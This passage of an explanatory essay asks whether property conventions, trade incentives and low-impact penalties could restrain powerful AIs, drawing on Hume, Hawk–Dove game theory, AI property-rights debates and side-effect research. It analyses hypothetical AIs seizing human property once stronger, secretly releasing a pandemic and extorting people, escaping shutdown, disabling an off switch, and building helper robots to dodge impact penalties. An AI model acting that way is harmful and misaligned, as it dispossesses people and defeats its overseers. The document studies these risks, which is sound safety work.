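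Critch says that a living system also needs an environment hospitable enough for it to survive, which he calls its niche. An AI that protected niches would keep a path open. But niches, unlike bodies, overlap. The villagers need the river to irrigate their fields, and the planner may need it to run its machines. Protecting everybody's niche brings back the problem of dividing scarce resources, which boundaries were supposed to solve.

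### Where a boundary and a property right come apart

A boundary in Critch's sense is a fact about what influences what. A property right is an entitlement to decide, and it can apply to things that are nowhere near the person who holds it. The two often coincide, as they do for someone's body or a home that its owner lives in, but they can also differ:

| Thing | Whose boundary contains it | Who is entitled to decide about it |
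|---|---|---|
| A stolen painting in the thief's house | The thief's | The owner |
| A rented flat | The tenant's | The tenant about visitors, the landlord about selling it |
| A car parked in another town | Nobody's | The owner |
| A field, a minute after its sale | The same as before the sale | The buyer |

An AI that respected only boundaries would leave a stolen painting with the thief and might take someone else's car. When a field is sold, no fence moves and no new barrier appears, but the seller loses the right to decide what to plant. To learn this, an agent would have to know about the contract and the customs that make it binding, because measuring physical influence around the field would not reveal the change.

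Critch's examples differ in this respect. A cell membrane or skin keeps most things out, but a low garden fence keeps out very little and works mostly because people accept that the garden belongs to someone. The same is true of many national borders. The commenter who asked about toxins also noted that boundaries could be used to formalise property rights or the sovereignty of towns, but that local law and custom determine where these boundaries run.

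The case for a division that doesn't depend on goals is therefore fairly good for bodies but much weaker for land, water, minerals and energy, which are the resources that instrumental convergence predicts AIs will want. The paperclip planner could leave every body and house in the valley alone and still take the river, because no boundary contains the river.

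## Why agents with opposed goals respect ownership, and when they stop

The paperclip planner and the villagers both want the river, and they share no larger goal that could settle who gets it. Most neighbours share no such goal either, yet they usually leave each other's things alone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered an explanation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He traced the main disturbances in society to external goods, which pass easily from one person to another. He thought that people who live together come to see how much they all gain when possession is secure, and gradually develop rules to protect it. On this account, property is a *convention*, a rule that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do.

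*Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice* lists three such rules: possession stays stable, property changes hands by consent, and people keep their promises. Hume thought the rules come from the same desires they restrain, and are "only a more artful and more refin'd way of satisfying them". A villager leaves a neighbour's sheep alone because he wants to keep his own. The two don't need a common aim, so Hume's account avoids Harms's objection that the chefs in the restaurant already share an end.

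It doesn't settle who should have the river, though. In *Of the Rules Which Determine Property*, Hume points out that a general rule of stable possession is useless until people can tell which goods belong to whom. He adds that the reason for assigning a thing to someone is not that this person or the public would benefit from it. So the planner cannot claim the river because it would use the water better, even though an internal market would have sold it the river for that reason.

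### A contest over the river

In many animal species, too, individuals seem to leave a territory to whichever arrived first. Biologists usually explain this with the Hawk–Dove game, associated with John Maynard Smith. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk always fights, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C. A Dove leaves if the other fights, and two Doves share the prize. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* sets out the standard version, in which two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average.

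Now add a third strategy, which biologists call Bourgeois: fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder. Suppose that V is 4, C is 10, and each animal is the owner in half of its encounters. The average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows why the rule lasts. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps the prize without a fight. Each animal earns 4 as the owner half of the time and 0 as the intruder otherwise, for an average of 2. A Hawk among them also earns 4 as the owner, but it gets into a fight whenever it is the intruder, so it averages only 0.5. A Dove averages 1. Because a rare Hawk or Dove does worse than the Bourgeois animals around it, the rule is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. Everyone is also better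 off under the rule than in a population of only Hawks and Doves, which settles at 40% Hawks and an average of 1.2.

The opposite rule, under which owners yield and intruders fight, is just as stable. Its followers earn 2 against each other, while Hawks and Doves again earn 0.5 and 1 against them. An animal that followed the ordinary ownership rule in this population would average −0.5, because it would fight whenever it was the owner and share the prize when it was the intruder. Self-interest explains why agents keep a convention they already have, but not which convention they adopt.

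According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the opposite rule is almost nonexistent in nature. To explain its absence, theorists have to add some difference between owners and intruders, such as owners valuing the territory more or finding it easier to defend. But these differences concern what the parties want and how strong they are, and the third premise was supposed to give a division of control that doesn't depend on what the parties want.

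The ownership rule also works only if both sides agree on who the owner is. The villagers may think they own the river because they have watered their fields from it for centuries, while the planner may think it owns the river because it built the first turbine. If both follow the rule, they fight, and each can expect −3.

Stability also depends on how strategies spread. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* models agents who meet in pairs and copy each other based on their payoffs. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, so in this model the only stable outcome of the Hawk–Dove game is that everybody becomes a Hawk, even though this leaves them all worse off. The same comparison favours Hawk over Bourgeois, because Hawk averages 0.5 when the two meet and Bourgeois averages −1.5. If developers copied whichever AI had won the last contest, they could erode a convention that benefited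 them all.

### When the intruder is stronger

So far both sides have had an equal chance of winning a fight. Let *p* be the intruder's chance of beating an owner who fights. Attacking is then worth

*p*V − (1 − *p*)C

to the intruder, compared with 0 for walking away. This is positive when *p* is greater than C/(V + C), which is 10/14, or about 0.71. At *p* = 0.6 an attack loses 1.6 on average, and at *p* = 0.8 it gains 1.2.

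By the same calculation, fighting a determined intruder is worth it for the owner only if *p* is below about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.71, neither side wants to fight an opponent who won't give way, so a convention can decide which of them yields. Above 0.71, the intruder does best by attacking, whether or not the owner resists. At *p* = 0.8, an owner who resists loses 7.2 on average, so giving up the river is better. The convention therefore protects the villagers only while the planner isn't too much stronger than they are.

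The threshold depends on what each side risks. An AI that keeps copies of itself elsewhere may lose little in a defeat. If it would lose 1 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the AI should attack even a much stronger owner.

In *Of Justice*, Hume calls public utility the sole origin of justice. But a rule can be useful to the public and still burden the one member strong enough to break it.

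The economist James Buchanan built a theory of rights on calculations of this kind. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) begins with people who live without law and divide their efforts between producing things, guarding them and taking them from others. A rough distribution emerges that reflects each person's skill at these activities. Everyone could then save effort by disarming and agreeing to respect certain holdings. People accept the agreement because of what they would expect without it, so if one party later grows much stronger and can expect more from a return to conflict, it has reason to demand new terms.

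An example from Salib and Goldstein shows how this could happen without any fighting. Suppose a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%. They can expect 72% from war and people only 8%. Peace is still better for both sides, but the AIs will no longer accept a division that leaves people with more than 28%. The earlier peace left people with more than 40%, so they would have to give up some of their property to keep it.

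A side that expects to be overtaken may decide to fight while it is still ahead. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Salib and Goldstein think it is one reason AIs could not trust a human promise never to shut them down. People who expected AIs to overtake them would be tempted to break the promise before that happened.

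### The case that AIs would respect property out of interest

Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company gains by replacing it with a better match, and an AI that can plan will expect this. In their model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

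A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be able to make ordinary contracts and hold property. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. An attack would end all future deals, which over time are worth more than anything the attacker could seize. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since neither side wants to hold back while the other attacks, but peace becomes one too.

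In the Hawk–Dove example, let *L* stand for whatever the intruder gives up by attacking, whether it wins or loses. The attack then pays only if

*p* > (C + *L*)/(V + C).

If the planner would lose trade worth 2, the threshold rises from 0.71 to about 0.86. If the trade is worth at least 4, the value of the river, no chance of victory is high enough, so trade can protect the villagers even from a planner that is certain to win.

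One defender of AI rights gave the example of an AI with roughly human abilities that wants only paperclips. If it stole them, it would risk deactivation, and then it could make no more. If the law let it own things, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also wants a social contract between people and AIs to replace one-sided control with mutual advantage.

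These arguments have a gap if people eventually have nothing to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to close it. His example is Alaska, where the property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

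Assadi argues that if AIs owned property under the same laws as people, they would have the same reason not to undermine those laws. People could live entirely off rents and dividends. In the formula, *L* would be the damage to the attacker's dealings with everyone else, so it could stay large even if the victims produced nothing.

Assadi does not think respect for property is part of human nature. He describes hunter-gatherers who expected a skilled hunter to share his kill, and who ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered one who refused. If he is right, AIs wouldn't need human instincts to respect property, which helps his case. But the example counts against the third premise, because people with much the same needs have settled on very different rules about who controls what.

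### Whether AIs could exclude only people

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, doubted that taking people's property would frighten AIs. If people no longer produce anything and AIs produce everything, an obvious line separates the two groups. An AI could then support cutting off everyone who produces nothing without fearing for itself.

Assadi's reply was that today's productive AIs will be obsolete one day too. Suppose there are several kinds of AI, and the weakest can see that newer models will replace it. Once replaced, it will have savings but do no useful work, like the people it helped to dispossess. Even the best AIs, which may never become obsolete, employ and trade with weaker ones, which might refuse to work for the same wages if they lost confidence in their own rights.

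How much this protects people depends on whether AIs would see the seizure of people's property as a precedent for the seizure of their own. Suppose an AI owns 100 and would gain 5 as its share if AIs seized everything people own. It should oppose the seizure if that would raise its chance of later losing all its own property by more than about 5 percentage points. An AI that owns 10,000 should oppose it if the chance rises by more than about a twentieth of a point. People would thus become safer as AIs grew wealthier. But if all AIs regard humans as a special case, the seizure doesn't raise their estimate of the risk to their own property, and none of them has this reason to object.

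Filan compared the situation to how people treat pigs. Humans don't start sparing pigs because AIs might follow their example. Assadi answered that most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also thinks people don't trade with most animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. AIs can talk to people, and large differences in sophistication need not prevent coexistence. Amazon doesn't bother a man selling ice cream on the beach, although he couldn't follow its contracts. However, the law protects him, and he has the same kind of claim on the state as Amazon's customers do. The example shows that unequal parties can live under one set of rules, but it is little evidence of what happens if the stronger party writes them.

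Assadi accepts that AIs might use better methods of coordination to exclude people, but he doubts that they would coordinate perfectly, because even rational parties hide information and struggle to commit to keeping promises. This argument is more persuasive for AIs with different goals than for copies of the same model. Copies that share a goal may not care which of them holds the property, so they would have little to fear from each other. Filan pointed out that an AI can run more copies of itself on computers it takes from a weaker AI, which makes conquest more attractive than it is for people. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

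These deterrents might also fail when nobody knows who harmed people. A critic of the case for AI rights imagined an AI that would profit from secretly starting a pandemic and had a 40% chance of getting caught. If the AI has 100, doubles it when nobody finds out, and loses everything otherwise, the gamble is worth 120 on average, more than the AI started with. In theory the AI and its potential victims could both gain by negotiating instead, but the AI would then be demanding payment for not releasing a disease. The critic feared that a stronger AI could repeat such demands until people had nothing left to offer, so people could lose all their property even if the bargaining stayed peaceful.

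In milder historical cases, only part of the property changes hands. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native American tribes to adopt modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in a partly forced sale. Assadi thinks the plan was economically rational, though he does not call it just. Andrew Jackson's government later broke its agreements with the Cherokees and took their land, which Assadi considers irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. Even the plan he considers rational would have taken most of the tribes' land, so the example only weakly supports the claim that a strong party will respect an existing division of control.

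Filan also concluded from the Cherokee case that property rights are hard to restore after someone breaks them. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing something. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would is about 63%, and others might then follow. Assadi suggested that AIs might police each other to prevent this.

### When one side no longer needs the others

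All of this assumes that an attacker still has something to fear or lose. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over everyone else combined, may have nothing to fear or lose. Assadi concedes that if one AI could do everything it needed by itself, it could take everybody else's property, and his proposal would offer no protection. He thinks such a sudden rise is unlikely, and gives a 5–10% chance that AI improves itself explosively through software alone. He puts the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at roughly 5–10% with property rights for AIs, and at perhaps twice that without them.

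His argument therefore depends on a slow transition in which AIs become part of the human economy before they outgrow it. The worst case he knows of is Tasmania, where British settlers wiped out nearly all the native population in the nineteenth century. He stresses that the difference in technology was enormous and that the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan notes that the gap between AIs and people will presumably become as large at some point. If so, the shared system would be people's only protection, and it would have to keep working after AIs could replace it.

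Salib and Goldstein reach a similar limit. Their argument excludes AIs that could reliably defeat humanity with little loss to themselves, because they think legal rights would make no difference in that case: "We are dead either way." But they expect this limit to be very high, because an attacker would have to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted, and would have to do without human labour. *Comparative advantage* can make that labour worth buying even from people who are worse at every task. An AI that is a thousand times better at research than at looking after servers may prefer to pay people to look after them, because that leaves it more time for research.

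Comparative advantage shows that an AI can gain from trade with humans, but it could gain more by taking what they own. Suppose human maintenance work is worth 3 a year to the planner after it has paid the wages, and the villagers' land and energy would be worth 10 a year to it. If it can seize them without expense or risk, it gains 7 a year by giving up the trade. This can happen even while an AI still has plenty of use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein recognise a version of this problem, in which AIs are short of something people need to survive, such as energy. They reply that a powerful AI might solve the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power. Even if it did, the villagers would have to survive until then.

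Legal titles may also lose their force when someone else gains the power to enforce or ignore them. In some pictures of the future, people live off shares in the companies that built the AIs. A critic pointed out that most shareholders have no direct way to affect an AI's values. The executives and officials who can affect those values, or whoever has the most military power, would decide whether the shares still counted. Titles do sometimes survive a conquest when the conquerors have a use for them. Assadi mentions that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern.

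### Policing and war

Assadi's suggestion that AIs could police each other creates a difficulty for the original proposal about subgoals. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post accepted that agents tend to be considerate of each other's subgoals, but argued that this fails completely in law enforcement and warfare, where the purpose is to interfere with someone else's plans. The methods are often indiscriminate as well, since a bomb that destroys an enemy's factory also destroys whatever stands next to it.

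Another commenter was unconvinced, and thought that someone acting against an adversary still has the usual reasons to avoid side effects. Suppose the planner could blow up a bridge that it will need later, and would lose 3 units of value by doing so. In peacetime it leaves the bridge alone. In a war, the enemy would lose 8 units without the bridge, and the planner values each unit of enemy loss at half a unit. The planner now gains 4 units and loses 3 by blowing up the bridge, so it goes ahead. The commenter is right that the planner's own losses still restrain it, because it would spare the bridge if it stood to lose more than 4 units. But harm to the enemy is now a reason to destroy the bridge, and the planner gives no weight to the harm to a neutral village that uses it.

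A third participant agreed that the argument fails in policing and war, but thought this matters less for some uses of AI. Research on AI alignment, for example, faces far less opposition than police work, so a considerate AI may be able to do useful work in a protected setting. But a system of property rights needs enforcers, and they will spend much of their time among adversaries.

### Respect that depends on power and respect by design

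Trade, fear of becoming the next victim and the threat of punishment all protect property by making an attack less worthwhile. An AI that respects property for these reasons will stop once it expects to gain more by attacking. An AI could also respect property because its design rules out taking what belongs to others. Such an AI would leave the river alone even if it had a 99% chance of winning and nothing to lose by fighting. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal needs this second kind of respect, because they want an AI to stay out of other people's way even when those people have no power over it.

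The Hawk–Dove game gives no reason to expect such restraint to appear by itself. At *p* = 0.8, an agent gives up an average gain of 1.2 each time it declines to attack. Training or competition that rewards agents for what they acquire will therefore favour agents without the restraint. Designers would have to build it in and stop later training from removing it.

They would also have trouble telling whether they had succeeded. At *p* = 0.5, an AI that respects the river by design and one that is only avoiding a damaging fight would both leave it alone. The villagers could watch the planner behave well for ten years while *p* stayed at 0.5 and still not know what it would do at 0.8.

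## Building an agent that respects the constraints

Designers who want to build an AI that respects ownership have to decide what it should aim at. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to avoid giving it a terminal goal, since a general-purpose mind must already be able to handle subgoals within subgoals and may not need a separate kind of goal at the top.

One commenter asked what such an agent would be optimising for, and thought the proposal was too vague to judge where it would lead. Another expected that designers would still have to specify something at the top, but thought a rough specification might be enough.

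### Goals that only serve each other

A third commenter pictured goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to whatever it serves. A terminal goal is a point that no arrow leaves. In an agent without terminal goals, every goal has an arrow leading to another goal, so if there are finitely many goals, the arrows must form a loop. In the commenter's example, someone playing a video game kills monsters to gain experience, and wants experience to kill monsters. The commenter suspected that people's goals always end in some basic drive, such as a wish for achievement, but that designers might be able to remove the terminal goals from an artificial mind.

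A loop does not determine how much anything in it is worth. Suppose killing monsters is worth 0.9 times as much as the experience it brings, and experience is worth 0.9 times as much as killing the monsters it helps to kill. Killing monsters is then worth 0.81 times its own value, so its value must be zero. If both factors are 1, any value fits, including a negative one. Designers would have to add some value from outside the loop to make the agent do anything, and that value would work much like a terminal goal.

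Another suggestion was to give the agent several candidate goals and have it maximise the product of its scores on them. Ordinary uncertainty about the goal doesn't make an agent cautious, because the average of several utility functions is another utility function to maximise. A product penalises a low score on any one goal more heavily than an average does. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first goal and 0 on the second, while another plan scores 40 on both. If the goals are equally likely, the first plan has the higher average, 50 to 40, but the second has the higher product, 1,600 to 0. An agent maximising the product would therefore hesitate to ruin anything that matters under one of its candidate goals.

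However, the result depends on where each scale starts. Adding 50 to every score on the second goal doesn't change what that goal favours, but the products become 5,000 and 3,600, and the agent returns to the first plan. Designers would therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each goal. This is the same problem as choosing a disagreement point in bargaining, so they would face the question of who is entitled to what before the agent calculates anything.

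Defenders of the idea replied that uncertainty was only one part of it. Another part was that an agent benefits from acting as though others shared its goal, whatever that goal is. But this still leaves open what the agent should maximise.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

One reader of the post suspected that the inventor of an older design, *attainable utility preservation*, had already worked out much of the mathematics. This design comes from research on low-impact agents, the nearest thing to a tested version of the fourth premise. Designers give the agent an ordinary task and add a penalty for *side effects*, changes that the task does not call for. They hope to do this without listing everything the agent should leave alone.

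Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise it for changing its ability to achieve them. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(*s*, ∅).

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

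Take a robot that has to reach a square behind a box. The quick route pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slower route pushes it to one side. Suppose the quick route is worth 1, the slower one is worth 0.95, and λ is 0.6. The robot has three auxiliary goals, and its ability to achieve them depends on what it does:

| | Robot back at the door | Box in the middle | Box by the window |
|---|---|---|---|
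| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Push the box into the corner | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box to one side | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the robot does nothing, its abilities add up to 2.4. Pushing the box into the corner changes them by 1.6 in total, so the penalty is 0.6 × 1.6/2.4 = 0.4 and the quick route is worth only 0.6. Pushing the box aside changes them by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.075 and the slower route is worth 0.875. The robot therefore takes the slower route.

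The auxiliary goals can be random, because a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers would have specified if they had thought harder. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's hope that many different goals imply similar constraints.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced, uses the states of the world in place of auxiliary goals. The penalty is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state *x*, compared with some baseline state *s*′:

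*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/N) × Σ max(ρ(*s*′; *x*) − ρ(*s*; *x*), 0).

N is the number of states. If the agent needs *k* steps to get from *s* to *x*, then ρ(*s*; *x*) is γ to the power *k*, where γ is at most 1. If the agent can never get there, ρ(*s*; *x*) is 0. A simpler rule that only required the agent to be able to return to its starting state would treat both routes alike. Pushing the box aside also breaks that rule, because pushing it back leaves the robot on the other side of the box. The simpler rule also treats breaking a hundred vases like breaking one.

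Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the agent is able to do, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. The difference matters when people are about to switch the agent off. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that escapes keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and only a penalty on gains discourages this.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving an agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks later. The bonus for each possible task depends on how quickly the agent could complete it from the state in which it leaves the world. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a robot that receives its tasks one at a time. When told to put block A in the red region, a short-sighted planner moves a white block into the blue region, then has to move it again when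 the next task is to put block B there. The anticipatory planner moves the white block straight to the white region, which takes slightly more effort at first but avoids the second move.

### What the experiments found

Most of these experiments took place between 2018 and 2021 in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the five that Turner and colleagues used in 2019, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to someone. With 30 random auxiliary goals, attainable utility preservation avoided all five mistakes, while relative reachability avoided three and an ordinary learning agent avoided two. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. But the successful version had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one disabled the off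 switch.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. They used just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network had produced from random exploration. The table compares the results with the same learning method without a penalty:

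| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A single, largely arbitrary goal could protect the green cells, which is some of the best evidence for shared constraints. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. The auxiliary goals were also all the agent's own, so the results do not show that it would protect something only others could use.

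The future-tasks agent avoided every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could calculate its bonus exactly. In the hardest puzzle they had to approximate the bonus, and the agent averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

More recently, Nayebi ranked five objectives for an agent and put a version of attainable utility preservation fourth, just above the ordinary task. The agent therefore may not accept more impact in return for doing the task better, which it could do under a penalty weighted by λ.

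### Compared with what?

A penalty for changing the world needs a *baseline*, a state to compare the result with. Researchers have tried three, and each can lead to strange behaviour:

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as the agent found it | Take sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase, collect the reward, then put it back in danger |
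| The world if the agent had done nothing at this one step | Open a door and leave it open, so that the wind breaks a vase |

The diner's meal is an irreversible change, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent it, even though the agent didn't cause it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The first version of their future-tasks agent also took the sushi, because uneaten sushi is useful for later tasks. They fixed this by giving the agent credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. In that case the diner would have eaten the sushi, so saving it earns no credit. They prove that in a world without chance events, this removes any reason to interfere.

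The vase trick is known as *offsetting*. In the 2018 experiment, a vase was about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break, and the agent got a reward of 50 for taking it off. Suppose the agent also loses 2 for every step in which the world differs from a baseline where it never acted. With 18 steps left, keeping the vase safe brings a penalty of 36, for a total of 14. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks after 3 steps, the penalty is only 6 and the total is 44. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalties with this baseline, and five made the agent put the vase back.

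Comparing one step at a time removes this incentive, because the agent receives a penalty for the rescue and would receive another for undoing it. But it leads to the problem with the door. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing it. Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise comparison in 2018, but by 2020 they recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had followed the default from the beginning.

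"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An AI driver would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Ownership would solve some of these problems. The sushi belongs to the diner, who may eat it, and the rescued vase has an owner who presumably wants it whole. A rights-respecting agent can leave both alone without comparing possible worlds. But someone has to tell the agent what belongs to whom, and low-impact methods were appealing because they didn't require this.

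An agent that has permission to open the door hasn't taken anything by opening it, so the designers still need a rule that makes it responsible for what follows. Rewarding an AI for keeping people's rights intact can also bring back interference. An AI that scored points for every villager who still controlled a field would have a reason to stop villagers from selling their fields.

### Protecting other people's options

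These penalties count only the agent's own options, so they would not stop it from locking the village gate and keeping the key. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own reward, with a weight the designers choose.

They tested the idea in a gridworld with a workshop that has only one key. Two agents each have to make a box there before they can leave, and every step costs a point. When both are active at once, the first agent's behaviour depends on the weight it gives to the second:

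| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the other uses the key | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile even if the first agent cares very little about the second, as long as it gives the second agent's points a weight above 1/90.

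In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and one of them has a garden on the shortest path. That agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener no weight, it goes straight through the garden. If it gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks around. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

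The gardener has no right to the garden in any of these cases. The garden's protection depends entirely on the weight, and at the highest weight the acting agent puts up a fence without asking the gardener or the third agent. An agent that respected rights would stay out of the garden at every weight and let the gardener decide about fences.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no realistic way to learn what others value, or to put different agents' rewards on one scale. In some versions of their method, an agent that expects to be penalized for its effects on others when it finishes a task has a reason never to finish. An agent that respects ownership would need less information about what others value and how their rewards compare, because it can stay out of someone's garden without knowing how much the owner values it.

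### Getting someone else to do it

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines whether an agent can avoid a penalty by building a helper. Suppose the paperclip planner would incur a large penalty for diverting the river, so it builds a second robot, which diverts the river while the planner stands still. If the penalty compares each of the planner's actions with doing nothing at that step, the planner incurs no penalty for standing still, whatever the robot does.

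Armstrong found that helpers are most useful for getting around limits on power. An agent penalized for becoming too capable can stay weak itself and build a strong helper. A helper is less useful when the penalty is for losing an ability. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent is still penalized for the loss even if it has a helper.

A reply in the discussion of Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* pointed out that building the robot is itself an action. If the agent forecasts the consequences, the penalty for building it covers the robot's later diversion of the river. This is a good answer if the forecast is accurate and reaches far enough ahead. But the agent is penalized only once, and everything the robot does later counts as something that would have happened anyway.

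This failure would carry over to a rights-respecting agent almost unchanged. If the rule is only that the AI itself must not take the river, a helper it builds can take it. Designers could base the rule on what happens to the villagers, so that the AI breaks it whenever something it built takes away their control of the river. But then the designers have to decide how far the AI's responsibility extends. A commenter on this research gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are to blame depends on Carl's age and much else, and people use many complex rules to decide. An AI that sells tools to the villagers would need similar rules about when it is responsible for what its customers do with them.

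### Brittle or crippling

Harms thinks constraints on an AI are "usually either brittle or crippling". For instance, he expects a corrigible agent to try to keep its actions reversible, but sees no way to turn this into a constraint that allows normal activity and stops the agent from exploiting the wording. He guesses that an agent strictly bound by all the constraints natural to subgoals would be more or less paralysed.

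Both problems appeared in the low-impact experiments. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore incurred the full penalty λ, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished, and when λ was too small, it pushed the crate into the corner. In SafeLife, too, the agent stopped moving when the penalty was high enough. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent becomes useful.

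For larger tasks, there may be no suitable penalty. Suppose the villagers ask an AI for a bridge worth 100, which causes 60 units of impact. By also seizing the river, the AI could gain another 40 while causing 20 more units of impact. Building the bridge alone is worthwhile only if λ is below 1.67, but seizing the river as well is worthwhile whenever λ is below 2. So no value of λ makes the AI build the bridge and leave the river alone. A property right can distinguish the two actions, because the villagers agreed to the bridge but not to losing the river. This is probably the best argument for building an AI around rights rather than impact, but Harms's worry about exploiting the wording also applies to rights.

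The main alternative to constraints is checking each plan against the final goal, which Harms calls forward-checking. He expects this to be more common in simple situations. But with many projects at once, there are too many combinations to check, which is why the internal market used prices.

Forward-checking also requires a final goal, which Wentworth and Lorell hoped to do without. Harms would have the agent stop and ask its principal when an action looks less reversible than usual, but an agent that only respects constraints may not have a principal. Harms was more interested in using the proposal to generate rules of thumb, or examples for training a corrigible AI, than in building an agent directly on the constraints.

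### Training for consideration

Wentworth and Lorell also proposed an experiment in which developers train an AI to solve problems together with many copies of itself or with other systems, in a fairly general environment, and see whether it acquires instrumental rather than terminal goals. An agent that hoards or hides resources, like the eggs in the restaurant, would make the whole team do worse, so training should discourage this.

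But the team would share a goal, so an agent could learn to be considerate to its teammates and still disregard everyone else. A more informative experiment would include bystanders whose losses don't affect the team's score. If the agent left their things alone anyway, that would be evidence for general corrigibility.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mathematically analyses a further problem with training on human judgements. People often choose something because of what it leads to, but common methods for learning rewards from people's choices treat each choice as evidence of immediate reward. An AI trained this way may see someone eat vegetables for their health and conclude that they enjoy them, even if they dislike the taste.

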